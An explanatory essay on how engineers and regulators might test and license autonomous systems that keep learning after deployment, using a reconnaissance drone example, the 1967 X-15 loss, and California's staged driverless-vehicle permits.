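# Testing and Licensing Autonomous Systems That Keep Learning

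## What is tested, at which stage, and where the licensing proposal came from

Testing an autonomous system means gathering evidence about how it behaves when no person directs each of its actions. Licensing it means permitting it, based on that evidence, to do particular work in particular surroundings. Engineers developed their testing practices on machines that do not change after testing, but some autonomous systems have software that keeps revising itself in service, so last month's test report may be out of date. Much of the work on this problem comes from the US Department of Defense and associated research bodies, because the armed forces want aircraft and vehicles that can operate where communications fail and no operator can step in.

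Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) wrote *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. The paper describes a reconnaissance drone that works out its own flight path to a target. In the example, high winds push the drone off its path and distort its estimates of its own speed, which leads to collisions where trees, buildings or utility poles stand in the way. If the drone's planner, the software that chooses the route, also kept adjusting itself based on past flights, the drone might pass a ridge on the left in March and on the right in June, even with the same target, map and wind.

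### Automation, autonomy and learning

In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a working group on testing distinguished autonomy from automation. An automated machine performs only the actions its designers specified, usually by simple rules, as when a drone flies through a list of waypoints. An autonomous machine can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it entered service. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence. It defines autonomy as people having delegated a task to a machine, and AI as one means of getting the task done. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) also separates the two.

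The 2015 working group took its definition from a National Research Council report on civil aviation, which defines adaptive systems as ones that both respond to their surroundings and learn from experience. For a tester, the difference between adapting and learning is large. An adaptive system adjusts its behavior to its surroundings while it runs. A learning system is an adaptive system whose response to the same input can change with experience.

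In a companion volume of technical appendices, Tate and colleagues use an engine to illustrate the difference between adapting and learning. If the engine sets its fuel-air mixture from the measured temperature, it adapts, and a given temperature always produces the same mixture. If it also records fuel consumption and changes the rule as the records accumulate, it learns. Testers then have to try it at several levels of experience and examine the algorithm that changes the rule. A more advanced engine would review all its data on temperature, humidity and pressure and keep refining its procedure for saving fuel, which could produce relationships that traditional testing would miss. On the drone, steering into a crosswind is adaptation. A battery estimate that improves over many flights is the milder sort of learning, and a planner that revises how it ranks routes is the stronger sort.

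A learning system, in the sense used here, goes on learning during operations. Unpredictable output doesn't prove that a system is learning, because a planner that draws candidate routes at random may return two different answers to one problem without having learned anything. A planner trained on thousands of simulated flights doesn't qualify either if engineers freeze its internal parameters before release. Its testers still have to ask whether the training data were representative and correctly labeled. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists that problem separately from the changes that continued learning causes after fielding.

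Testers can also switch off a system's learning temporarily. Tate and colleagues suggest doing this to get a baseline of how the system behaves before experience changes it. Testing it this way is no easier than testing any other complex system. Their example of such a change is an aircraft that, after its brakes overheat on one landing, brakes more gradually, uses more runway or comes in slower on the next.

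### Six questions about one aircraft

| Activity | What it asks about the drone |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the drone meet its written requirements, such as keeping 30 meters from every obstacle? |
| Validation | Does it do what its users need, in the places where they will fly it? |
| Developmental testing | Where does the design still fail, and is this version better than the last? |
| Operational testing | Can an ordinary unit get its reconnaissance done with the drone in realistic wind and terrain? |
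| Certification | Does an approval authority formally accept that the drone meets a specific requirement? |
| Licensing | May this drone fly this kind of mission, in this area and this weather? |

A drone can pass verification, which checks that it meets its specification, and still fail validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. For example, a drone required to stay 30 meters from every wall may do so and never get close enough to photograph the courtyard its users care about. Verification and validation are purposes, whereas developmental and operational testing are stages at which testing happens, and a single test flight can serve both purposes.

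Test results go to a certification board and then to a senior official, the milestone decision authority, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the 2015 Department of Defense strategy, the results themselves do not "imply certification, or give authority to operate." Tate and colleagues use "certification" for individual claims about a system, for example that the drone can detect man-made structures in flight, and "license" for the permission that rests on a collection of such claims. Their model is the driver's license, which a licensing authority grants when it has sufficient assurance, without requiring proof beyond all doubt. The Air Force Test Center still uses the comparison with human trainees, listing a "Pilot Training Approach" among its five principles for testing airborne autonomy.

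### The ordinary sequence and its assumption

Defense programs have traditionally done these activities in a fixed order. Sponsors write the requirements. For example, a drone might have to find a vehicle at a stated distance and avoid obstacles on the way. Developers design and build the system. Developmental testers look for faults, first in components and then in the whole aircraft, and the developers fix what they find. Operational testers then have representative users try the drone under realistic conditions. If the decision authority accepts the results, the drone enters service, perhaps with some follow-on testing. Engineers draw the process as a V, with specification and design down the left side and tests of larger and larger assemblies up the right.

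Under official policy, testers are supposed to start earlier than this picture suggests. DoDI 5000.89, a standing Pentagon instruction, calls for developmental testers to be involved while sponsors are still writing requirements, so that the requirements are measurable, testable and achievable. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testers have often done little at that stage in practice. The 2015 working group wanted most of the testing effort to come before final assembly, with the last tests used to check the evidence already gathered. By 2025 the department's guidance recommended a continuum of overlapping tests instead of separate stages.

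The traditional order assumes that the configuration under test is the one that enters service. Haugh and colleagues write that traditional testers judge a system "as it is today", whereas learning in service obliges them to predict the system "as it might become". For a drone that does not learn in service, the assumption holds until someone installs a software update, which has a date, a version number and a person who can order a retest. A drone that learns in service changes its own configuration as it flies, with no such update to prompt a retest.

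The 2015 Department of Defense strategy is inconsistent about how thoroughly ordinary software is tested. Early on, it describes standard practice as testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs, a goal that autonomy makes unattainable. Later it rejects as "misguided" the assumption that current software is tested exhaustively, and explains that such software passes through quality steps and checklists that raise people's confidence in it. The later passage is more believable, since even modest programs have more states than anyone can test. It is therefore fairer to compare the learning drone with ordinary aircraft software, whose testing is also incomplete, than with a perfectly tested machine.

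### The four difficulties

In April 2011, the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priority research areas. The department later organized the work under an Autonomy Community of Interest, a network that drew on its laboratories and test organizations. Testing was already a known obstacle. A 2010 Air Force study had found that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified without suitable verification and validation methods, which were lacking. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing altogether because it was needed quickly for the wars of the time. The Community's testing group held workshops in fiscal year 2013 and published four enduring difficulties in the 2015 strategy.

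A system's state space is the set of all the situations it can be in. State-space explosion occurs because each new condition multiplies the number of those situations. Suppose ten conditions, such as wind speed, light and tree height, affect the drone's choice of route, and testers try each at five levels. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each took one flight hour, testing them all would take more than 1,100 years of continuous flying, and an eleventh condition would multiply that by five. The working group added that an autonomous system may have several possible outputs for each input, and that testers had no established metrics for success across such a space.

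In an unpredictable environment, there is no fixed limit on the number of cases. The drone is useful because it can fly over ground that nobody has surveyed, and some of what it meets there makes its own choices. A driver who spots the drone may drive under the trees, the drone replans, and the driver reacts again. Past events can also add cases. If the planner's choice depends on three successive situations instead of only the present one, the ten million cases above become about 9 × 10²⁰.

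Emergent behavior arises when parts that work as designed interact badly. For example, a drone's planner might learn to use tree lines as shelter from strong wind while its collision-avoidance routine steers away from trees. Together they could leave the drone weaving back and forth in the gusts, even though each part could pass its own test. Testers normally use a statistical method called design of experiments to choose an affordable set of trials. The working group questioned how far that method would apply to software that makes decisions adaptively, and asked what sort of test environment would be realistic enough to reveal harmful interactions.

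Human-machine communication, the last of the four, concerns handoffs between the drone and its operator and the information they can exchange. The working group treats trust as a state of the operator's mind, formed by perception and experience, rather than a property of the machine. People abuse automation when they trust it too much and stop using it when they trust it too little. An operator who spent the spring watching the drone pass to the left of the ridge has come to expect that route, which the June planner will change. The group also cites the National Research Council's point that regulators could once assess aircraft and crew separately because the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence. Once software shares in the decisions, separate assessments miss how the aircraft and crew work together.

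These four difficulties do not separately cover how the learning drone may change after fielding. Tate and colleagues note that the difficulties are not unique to autonomous or learning systems, although autonomy and learning make them worse. A drone that had stopped learning would face all four. Learning appears in the list only as a contributor to state-space explosion, even though the working group elsewhere calls intelligent, learning and adaptive software the hardest component to test. In 2018, Haugh and colleagues drew a list of ten challenges from Pentagon training materials, with change after fielding as a separate item. The Institute for Defense Analyses says its analysis of ten such challenges led to a Defense Acquisition University course, which has been open to the acquisition workforce since September 2019. The 2025 guidebook gives "dynamic learning" its own heading among thirteen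 specific challenges.

### The study that proposed licensing

The 2015 strategy included an early form of the licensing idea. It expressed the hope that autonomous systems would one day establish precedents through past performance, somewhat as case law does, and that "training" would become a method of certification. The Community of Interest promoted a similar concept called Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned IDA to assess the benefits and challenges of such a scheme in a project named "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems". According to IDA's documentation, the work ran from January through March 2016. It produced IDA Paper P-5325, which is the framework by Tate and colleagues, and the companion volume, to which outside specialists in formal methods, autonomy and simulation contributed.

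Its main finding is that traditional developmental and operational testing "will not generally be sufficient" to establish that autonomous systems are safe and effective. Licensing has the "potential" to support confident fielding, provided that developers and testers take on new or modified work throughout a system's life. They would have to state safety and effectiveness requirements explicitly and use formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. They would also need normative models, which set out what good behavior looks like, and a virtual test bed for running the real software. Monitoring would continue while the system runs, and systems that learn would need periodic recertification. Tate and colleagues accept that the test phase for systems that learn may never end.

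P-5325 proposes a licensing process but does not test it. IDA did not license any drones or measure whether the process improves safety over the ordinary sequence, so the case for the framework rests on argument and on precedents from software assurance, chiefly in safety-critical fields such as aviation and medicine. Tate and colleagues say they cannot tell in advance how to approach every step or how hard the remaining work will be. Developers lacked good ways to turn requirements in ordinary language into specifications that a machine can test. There was no settled method for judging how much confidence a mixture of proofs, test results and other evidence justifies, and little had been written on how to combine licenses for separate modules into a license for the whole system. All of these problems needed more detailed work before anyone could build the proposed test bed. Tate and colleagues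 judged that, as of 2016, progress in testing was "insufficient to support fielding of autonomous systems that have learning capability".

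## How learning in service breaks the link between test and behavior

Just by flying, a learning drone gradually becomes different from the version that was tested. Its software uses stored numbers, called parameters, to turn sensor readings into actions, and experience changes those numbers.

### How one flight changes the next

Suppose the drone's planner estimates how much energy each route past a ridge will take and chooses the route with the lower estimate. In March the estimates are 50 watt-hours for the left side and 55 for the right, so the drone passes on the left. Then an unusual gust raises the energy used on one flight to 80. The planner moves its estimate for the left a fifth of the way toward 80, from 50 to 56, and the drone passes on the right on the next flight. That flight and the ones after it use 55, as expected, so the drone keeps flying on the right and collects no data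 that could correct its estimate for the left. A single gust has permanently changed its route, even though the left side still takes less energy on most days.

The planner updated its estimate as its designers intended. Let xₜ be the situation on flight t, θₜ the planner's parameters and aₜ its action. The planner π chooses aₜ = π(xₜ, θₜ). What happens next, eₜ, depends on both the surroundings and the action, and an update rule U then sets the parameters for the following flight to θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, eₜ). Tests in March provide evidence about π with March's parameters. To predict the drone's behavior in June, testers would also have to understand U and know roughly what will happen on the flights in between, which depends partly on the drone's actions.

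Mathematical proofs about the software have a similar weakness. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to a system developed with formal methods may invalidate the proofs unless engineers reapply the methods to the changed version. A proof remains valid after the system learns only if it covers every value the parameters could take.

### What testers must try on three engines

The engine that Tate and colleagues use to separate adaptation from learning also shows how the amount of testing grows. If a fixed rule sets the fuel-air mixture from the temperature, testers can run the engine at, say, 12 temperatures and check the mixture and fuel consumption at each. Unless wear has changed the engine, the results still apply a year later.

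Testing the engine that revises its rule from its fuel records at the same 12 temperatures and five levels of experience would take 60 runs. Even 60 may be too few, because the engine could learn a different rule from 1,000 hours in Alaska than from 1,000 hours in Arizona. Testers could also examine the algorithm that changes the rule by giving it fuel records for which they already know the best mixture, or records from a faulty sensor, and checking the rule it produces.

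For the engine that keeps refining its own method, a test plan built around temperature could miss the point at which humidity starts to affect the mixture. Tate and colleagues specify no tests for this engine, although they expect simulation to help explore and bound the conditions it might meet. Testers would need to know both how the engine behaves now and which changes it can make to its own method, and they can't list those changes by running it at different temperatures.

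### Why the same test can give two results

*Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) uses the term nondeterminism for uncertainty about what a system will do. External nondeterminism comes from the environment, for example from sensor data, messages or starting settings. Testers can in principle control it, for example by repeating the same wind in a simulator. Internal nondeterminism comes from the system itself, for example from random choices or the timing of parallel tasks. It can make the same test give different results on different runs, and testers struggle to measure how many of the possible choices they have covered.

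NASA's Remote Agent was experimental software that ran the Deep Space One probe without ground control. It froze when it first took charge of the probe, because of an unlikely coincidence in the internal timing of two parallel tasks. That timing had never occurred in a year of testing and about 610 documented test runs. Controllers reactivated the software two days later, and it met all its objectives.

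Tate and colleagues classify learning as internal nondeterminism, since the system changes its own behavior. Menzies and Pecheur classify it by method. They treat learning as a random process if the algorithm makes random choices, and as an environmental one if the changes follow from the incoming data. Their division is more useful to a tester. If the drone's software makes no random choices and its timing has no effect, two copies that start with the same parameters and receive the same experience in the same order will end up identical. A team that recorded everything the drone sensed could then replay its history on the ground and rebuild the June planner. If the algorithm does make random choices, the team would also need a log of those. Menzies and Pecheur recommend instrumenting a system so that testers can see and control its internal choices, which in effect makes the choices external.

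### Five criteria for judging a learner

Menzies and Pecheur propose five criteria that testers can apply to any learning method.

A learner has external validity if its conclusions hold for data it has not seen. Menzies and Pecheur cite a model of software development effort whose predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with actual effort in its training data, but below 0.25 in data from another project. The usual check is cross-validation, in which testers divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. But if all ten parts come from desert flights, the drone could do well on every part and still do badly over forest.

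The learning rate describes how performance changes as data accumulate. Menzies and Pecheur trained one type of learner on growing shares of six data sets and shuffled each set 20 times. On two sets, accuracy rose and then leveled off before the data ran out. On two others it leveled off almost at once, and on the remaining two the learner needed more data than the set contained. In flight, an aircraft's survival can depend on this rate. If the flaps on the left wing suddenly freeze, a controller that needs ten minutes to adapt perfectly may be no use.

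Anomaly detectors filter a learner's inputs and outputs. An input filter rejects data unlike anything the learner has handled, and an output filter catches strange conclusions before they affect the rest of the system. Menzies and Pecheur demonstrate a filter on flight-simulator data with five kinds of failure. Data from one kind fell mostly inside the familiar region, while much of the data from another fell well outside it. An aircraft might hand control to its pilot when it meets unfamiliar data, but a drone out of radio contact can't. A strict filter also discards the novel experience that the drone may most need to learn from.

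A learner is stable if it reaches the same conclusions on different runs. In a comparison that Menzies and Pecheur cite, researchers ran two learners ten times each to estimate software costs. A neural network usually reached the same answer, but genetic programming, which mutates candidate programs at random, could give a different answer each time.

A learning system is readable if a person can follow what it has learned. From 506 records of Boston housing, one learner built a decision tree so large that Menzies and Pecheur call it virtually unreadable. Another learner reduced the same data to two conditions, one on the number of rooms and one on the local schools. Of the 38 homes that met both conditions, 97 percent were in the highest price class, but this short rule does not cover most of the data.

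Menzies and Pecheur set no passing thresholds for the five criteria. Most of their examples also use fixed data sets, whereas a drone in service affects what data it collects. The drone that stopped flying on the left of the ridge could have a stable, readable planner, and its estimate could still be wrong.

### Lessons from the test range, diverging fleets and forgotten skills

Tate and colleagues point out that test inputs cause a learning system to adapt. The adaptation may prepare the system for service, or the tests may vary too little for it to survive an extreme event in the field. The order of the trials may also matter. Ten trials have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the system could finish in a different state after each. Testers can make the trials comparable by restoring a saved copy of the parameters before each one, but then they don't see how accumulated experience changes the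 system.

Units of the same model also come to behave differently from one another. Suppose each drone stores the number of degrees to turn into the wind for each meter per second of crosswind. The best value is 2 over open fields and 1 in sheltered valleys, and every flight moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward the best value for that flight. Two drones leave the factory with a value of 1.5. After ten flights, the drone flown only over fields has reached about 1.83 and the one flown only in valleys about 1.17. In a crosswind of 10 meters per second, the first turns about 18 degrees into the wind and the second about 12. A fleet of 200 drones could contain 200 versions of the planner, so inspectors could not judge the whole fleet by testing one drone.

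The same arithmetic shows how new learning erases old competence. A drone flies over fields until its value is 2, then moves to the valleys. After 20 flights there, its value has dropped to about 1.12. In the 10-meter-per-second crosswind, its error in the valleys has shrunk from 10 degrees to about 1, but its error over fields has grown from zero to almost 9. Tests in the valleys would show steady improvement, and only repeating the old test over fields would reveal the loss.

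Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it happens in neural networks, where many skills depend on the same parameters. Engineers can reduce it by training on stored records of old flights along with new ones. In the crosswind example, an even mixture would keep the value near 1.5 and leave an error of about 5 degrees in both fields and valleys. A drone with a separate value for each would forget nothing, but its designers would have had to know in advance that terrain mattered. The example shows how forgetting happens, but its figures don't predict how much a real drone would forget, because a large network has room to keep many skills separate.

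An opponent can exploit the update rule too. Tate and colleagues describe an adversary who "teaches" a system when little is at stake, so that it behaves in an exploitable way when a lot is at stake. Someone who wants the drone to pass on the right of the ridge could fly kites on the left during routine patrols, forcing long detours. In the ridge example, one high-energy flight was enough to change the route. An anomaly detector might not help, since a kite is an ordinary obstacle and the detour records would look normal. Tate and colleagues therefore want testers to try to exploit the learning as an adversary would.

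### The loss of the X-15 in 1967

On November 15, 1967, the third X-15, an experimental rocket plane, broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident in which the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system died.

The controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given error. The gain had to change because a surface must move further in thin air to have the same effect. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised the gain until signs of instability appeared and then cut it back. The gain changed during a flight, but the rule for changing it stayed the same, so the MH-96 adapted without learning in the sense used here. It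 was more like the engine with the fixed temperature rule than a planner that rewrites its estimates over many flights.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight to the second. A B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, according to NASA (2015), and staff had assumed it would be safe at any altitude. Warning lights for the computer and the instruments came on, and the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Near the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet, Adams was relying on an attitude instrument in a mode that pilots seldom used. He then took direct control of the thrusters, and Barshi and colleagues find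 that his inputs fit a reading of the instrument in its normal mode, so he may have misread it.

At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, another NASA study, puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds after his report and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second, an oscillation called a limit cycle. The aircraft started to break up at 10:34:54.

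Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from those oscillations. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, which NASA says people considered benign within its own subsystem. But Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident. They also conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control. Because the aircraft's 64 earlier flights had not included this combination of faults, the accident is better treated as evidence about test records, not about machine learning.

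NASA also mentions that years of modifications had left the three X-15s with different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. The differences did no harm on most flights but caused confusion when something went wrong. Learning drones could diverge from one another even if nobody modified them.

NASA has continued to work on adaptive control. In 2013 it flew an F/A-18 through more than 100 trajectories to test an adaptive component for its Space Launch System rocket. The component adjusts the output of a conventional controller with fixed gains. NASA reasons that engineers could optimize a fixed controller before launch if they knew the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, but in practice they never do. It cites a review of launch vehicle data from 1990 to 2002, which found that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated more than 40 percent of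 failures that resulted from other malfunctions. That category is much broader than adaptive control, so the figure indicates the possible value of better control in general.

### Freezing the system

The simplest response to all these problems is to switch off learning before release and leave it off. The parameters in service are then the ones that testers examined. Every drone in the fleet runs the same planner, new terrain can't erase old skills, and nobody can train a drone to behave badly in the field. But an opponent could still deceive a drone on a particular day, or tamper with its training data before release. Any later change would arrive as an ordinary software update, which testers could check first.

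A frozen system loses the benefits of learning in service. The aircraft with overheated brakes would land the same way next time and overheat them again, and a drone's battery estimate would get worse as the battery aged. Engineers can recover some of the benefits by collecting flight records, retraining the planner on the ground and sending a tested update to the whole fleet. This takes longer than learning in flight, and how much the delay matters depends on the mission.

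Planetary exploration offers the strongest case against freezing. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) argues that spacecraft for the outer solar system must be able to change their behavior after arrival. A trip to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so engineers can't send a series of missions and improve the design each time. Even on Mars, fixed designs have encountered unexpected conditions. The InSight lander's heat probe failed to reach its target depth, probably because the soil was less cohesive than expected, and the first rock that the Perseverance rover tried to sample crumbled to powder.

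These examples make a clearer case for flexible machines than for learning without supervision. Better software alone might not have got InSight's probe any deeper. When the asteroid Bennu turned out to be rockier than expected, the OSIRIS-REx mission replaced its laser-based navigation for the touchdown with an experimental vision-based method, and people on Earth could consider and approve the change. The case for learning on board is stronger when a machine must respond before any message could reach it, as a drone must when an enemy jams its radio.

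A frozen system can also fail because its environment changes. If engineers freeze the crosswind value at 2 after perfect tests over fields, the drone will be 10 degrees off in the valleys whenever the crosswind reaches 10 meters per second, and it will never improve. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) treats a changed environment and a changed system alike, since either can weaken or invalidate the original verification. The paper adds that a system can alter its own environment. For example, once drivers have learned to hide from the drone's regular patrols, its old test results will overstate how many vehicles it can find. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the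 whole system will fail safely in unforeseen conditions.

Leahy and colleagues would like autonomous systems to track how far they have moved from the conditions in which they were first verified and to warn their users. A system might also rerun its own tests, but someone would then have to verify the software that runs them. In the example Leahy and colleagues give, a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required, but the monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. A vehicle that doesn't learn in service cannot work out a new way of braking, so its designers have to choose and test the fallback before release.

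## What a license would permit, and how it would widen

No test program can cover every situation a learning drone may meet, so Tate and colleagues want an authority to license it only for work that the evidence already supports. The authority could extend the license as testers and users gather more evidence. How well this works depends on how precisely the license sets its limits, and on whether evidence gathered within those limits is any guide to conditions outside them.

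### The four parts of a license

Tate and colleagues would have the license specify missions, environments and a concept of operations, meaning a plan for how people will use the system. They discuss the mode of human control separately, but it belongs in the license too, because a drone whose operator can overrule it poses different risks from one that flies alone. A first license for the reconnaissance drone might set these limits:

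| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Missions | Photograph a vehicle or building that the crew has named |
| Operating contexts | Daylight, flat open ground, wind below 5 meters per second |
| Concept of operations | A trained crew of two flies one drone at a time and stays in radio contact |
| Mode of human control | The drone plans each route, and the operator approves it before takeoff |

Each part affects what testers have to show. If the operator approves every route, testers need to measure how often operators notice a bad one. If the same crew later flies five drones at once, the operator has less time to check each route, so the earlier results may no longer apply, even though the aircraft, mission and weather are the same.

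The license therefore covers people and machine together. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, compares them to a driver and a car. Approval to use a car on commercial roads doesn't cover off-road military use, and a license to drive a car doesn't cover motorcycles or large trucks. Sometimes an authority might approve only certain combinations of people and systems.

Modes of control range from close control, in which a person steers the drone or often overrides it, to full autonomy, in which the drone mostly reports its status, asks for information and offers suggestions. Tate and colleagues doubt that all the modes would be licensed at the same time, but they hope that successful operation in the easier modes will add to confidence in the harder ones. That may be too optimistic, since testers learn a lot about the camera, motors and radio from flights in which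 a person steers, but little about the planner. They could learn more about the planner by running it in the background and recording the routes it would have chosen, although they wouldn't see how those routes turned out.

A license can be widened without giving the system more autonomy. For example, a crew could get permission to fly in stronger wind while the operator still approved routes. Tate and colleagues draw on Coactive Design, an approach to robotics that treats people and machines as interdependent teammates. Its proponents think the right amount of autonomy is whatever makes the team perform best, and Tate and colleagues expect that amount to fall between the minimum and the maximum.

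### Wind and obstacles as a grid

In IDA's example, wind is the drone's main weakness and obstacles make it dangerous. Tate and colleagues suggest licensing the drone in this order:

| | Flat, open ground | Trees, buildings or utility poles |
|---|---|---|
| Light wind | First | Next, as a separate license |
| Strong wind | Next, as a separate license | Last, as part of general operations |

They list several kinds of evidence that could count: formal proofs about the design, test results, comparisons of actual behavior with predicted and ideal behavior, earlier certification of related claims, and operating history in similar conditions. They don't prescribe which evidence each cell needs. To open the first cell, testers would need to show that the drone finds its targets, follows its planned path and gets home before its battery runs out. For strong wind over open ground, they would also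 measure how far gusts push it off its path and how wrong its speed estimates become. For obstacles in light wind, they would check how early it detects poles and walls and how much clearance its planner leaves.

A drone can pass in both of the middle cells and still fail in the last. Suppose it strays up to 12 meters from its path in strong wind. Over open ground there is nothing to hit, so it passes. Among trees in light wind, it strays only 2 meters and the planner keeps its path 10 meters from any tree, so it also passes. Among trees in strong wind, a 12-meter error can carry it through the 10-meter margin and into a tree.

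Errors in its speed estimates can cause similar trouble. If the drone is flying at 15 meters per second but its software estimates 12, it will reach a wall 60 meters away in four seconds instead of five. Losing that second would do no harm over open ground.

Testers who had kept their measurements could have predicted the collision with the tree by comparing 12 meters with 10. If they had recorded only that the drone passed both tests, they would have missed the danger. Even with the measurements, their prediction might be wrong, because wind swirls around buildings and could push the drone more than 12 meters off its path there. Testers therefore have to test the conditions together, in flight or in a realistic simulation, before the authority licenses the drone.

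Each new type of condition multiplies the number of cells in the grid, a problem known as state-space explosion, so the grid soon becomes too large to open one cell at a time. Engineers would have to justify treating some conditions as independent so that evidence from one cell could apply to others. They would then have to concentrate their tests on combinations of conditions that might interact.

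Flights in a newly opened cell of the grid change the planner and may make it perform worse in an old one, just as, in the crosswind example, 20 flights in the valleys worsened the drone's handling over fields. Before the authority adds new terrain to a learning drone's license, testers should repeat the tests for the old terrain after the drone has gained experience of the new.

Tate and colleagues also suggest licensing learning in stages. Designers could build the reasoning software in tiers and put the more sophisticated behavior, which is harder to license, in the higher tiers. A drone might then enter service with a battery estimate that improves with use and a fixed route planner, and get permission for a learning planner later. This is possible only if the designers choose a tiered architecture early in development.

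### Fielding early on a narrow license

An authority can release a system once its license covers enough useful work. Tate and colleagues give the example of an aircraft meant to fly reconnaissance day and night, in all weather, with several sensors. Its first license might cover only daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind. Users would get a working aircraft sooner, and its flights would provide evidence for a wider license. Test results from newer versions could also inform the licenses of aircraft already in service.

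Deciding how much useful work is enough takes judgment. Tate and colleagues say that the threshold may differ from the one in the original requirements and that developers, testers and users will know it when they see it. A flexible threshold means a program doesn't have to wait for abilities that nobody needs yet. But a program that is late or over budget could declare that whatever it has built is sufficient, so the authority should judge dependability separately from usefulness.

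Field data also include little about conditions outside the license, where the authority most needs evidence. A drone licensed only for light wind collects almost no data about strong wind, however often it flies. A thousand flights in light wind could show how often the camera fails, how well crews manage handoffs and how often a forecast is wrong. The few unexpected gusts would be informative, but too rare and haphazard to support a license for strong wind. Test crews have to collect that evidence by deliberately flying outside the license's limits, with safeguards that ordinary users lack. A staged system therefore needs separate permissions for testing and for service.

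### Task-based certification

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes a similar approach called task-based certification. Testers judge whether a system can do the tasks its mission depends on, instead of checking it against individual requirements. The system can then enter service for some tasks before it is ready for others, much as human operators qualify step by step during training.

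Testers divide each task into subtasks. For the drone, photographing a courtyard might involve finding the building, planning a route, holding position and returning. Testers write realistic scenarios that include threats and unexpected events. They measure accuracy, efficiency, time and safety, then adjust the system and the scenarios before the next round. They do not certify the system for any task on which it has not proved trustworthy enough.

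The guidebook organizes certification around tasks and represents operating conditions in the scenarios. A certificate for photographing courtyards could therefore be based on scenarios with hardly any wind. IDA's grid makes operating conditions harder to overlook. Unlike IDA's certification of individual claims, a task-based certificate supports permission for limited operations, so it serves much of the same purpose as IDA's license.

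Dividing a task into subtasks also brings back the problem that abilities tested separately may fail in combination. A drone might plan routes and hold its position well in separate trials, yet reach the courtyard with too little battery to stay there.

The guidebook acknowledges that good scenarios take time and resources, that judging complex decisions can be subjective, and that the method assumes a system will keep improving, though some applications don't need it to. It also recommends letting certification standards evolve with the technology. Two drones with the same certificate could then have met different standards, so each certificate should record which version of the standards applied. The guidebook's entry on the method gives no worked example of a certified vehicle and, for more information, refers readers to a framework for writing information system requirements.

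### California's driverless permits

California already issues staged permits for driverless vehicles on public roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the sequence. Manufacturers test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy vehicles commercially. The minimum distances in autonomous mode are:

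| Purpose | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Driverless testing, before driverless deployment | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Further testing, to widen a deployment permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the operational design domain, its equivalent of IDA's operating context, as the conditions a system is designed to work in, including weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. Manufacturers must drive the test miles throughout the domain they intend to use. At each testing stage, truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles outside California if they provide the same reports.

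California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the stated domain. The manufacturer must list conditions the vehicles can't handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, and describe what the vehicles do when they encounter one. Heavy trucks may use only specified routes. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

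California's rules also cover human control and the concept of operations. A remote driver can steer or brake a vehicle, while a remote assistant can only send it advice or new goals. Remote drivers need a driver's license and a DMV permit, and assistants may answer only the types of request they are trained and certified to handle. When emergency officials close an area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

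To widen its permit, a manufacturer has to apply before making any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a new geographic area
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one
- the removal of a listed restriction, such as the one on fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

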